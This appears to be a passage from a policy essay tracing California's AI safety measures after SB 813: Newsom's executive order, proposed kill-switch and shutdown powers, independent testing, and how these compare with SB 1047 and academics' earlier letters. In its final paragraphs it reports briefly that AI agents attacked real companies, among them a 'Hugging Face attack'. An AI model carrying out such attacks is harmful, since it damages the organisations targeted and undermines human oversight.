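Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger AI laws within two months. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) lists ideas that include an emergency "kill switch" for advanced models, similar to the shutdown duty in SB 1047, and an independent verification organisation inside each leading AI laboratory. If the legislature agrees to the second idea, SB 813 may matter more than its voluntary form suggests, because the state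 would already have a way to approve these organisations.

The recommendations followed in November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes mandatory state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

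These proposals go well beyond SB 1047. That bill would have let each developer write its own safety protocol, and the Attorney General would have needed a judge's order to stop a dangerous model. In 2024, the professors presented self-assessment as a sign that the bill was reasonable, but the new recommendations would no longer let companies set basic standards. The proposals were still only recommendations in November 2026, and most would need new legislation.

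The four outside experts who advised on the recommendations included Hadfield, who had also reviewed the draft California Report, but none of the four professors. Ideas from the SB 813 letter could plausibly have reached the governor's office through her, but her role does not connect the letters for SB 1047 to that office.

Newsom's office cited the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents as the reason for the September order. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributed his "change of tune" to growing public alarm and noted that he was likely to run for president in 2028. The industry's position had also changed. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quoted at length, Amodei compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs and argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models. The professors had argued from the examples of aircraft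 and medicines in 2024, but these are such familiar examples of safety regulation that the similarity is only weak evidence that the professors influenced Amodei.

The signers had predicted that rejecting the bill's basic measures would later look like a mistake. Newsom returned to some of those measures, which fits that prediction. But he had known the professors' arguments since August 2024, and he reconsidered only after AI agents had attacked real companies.
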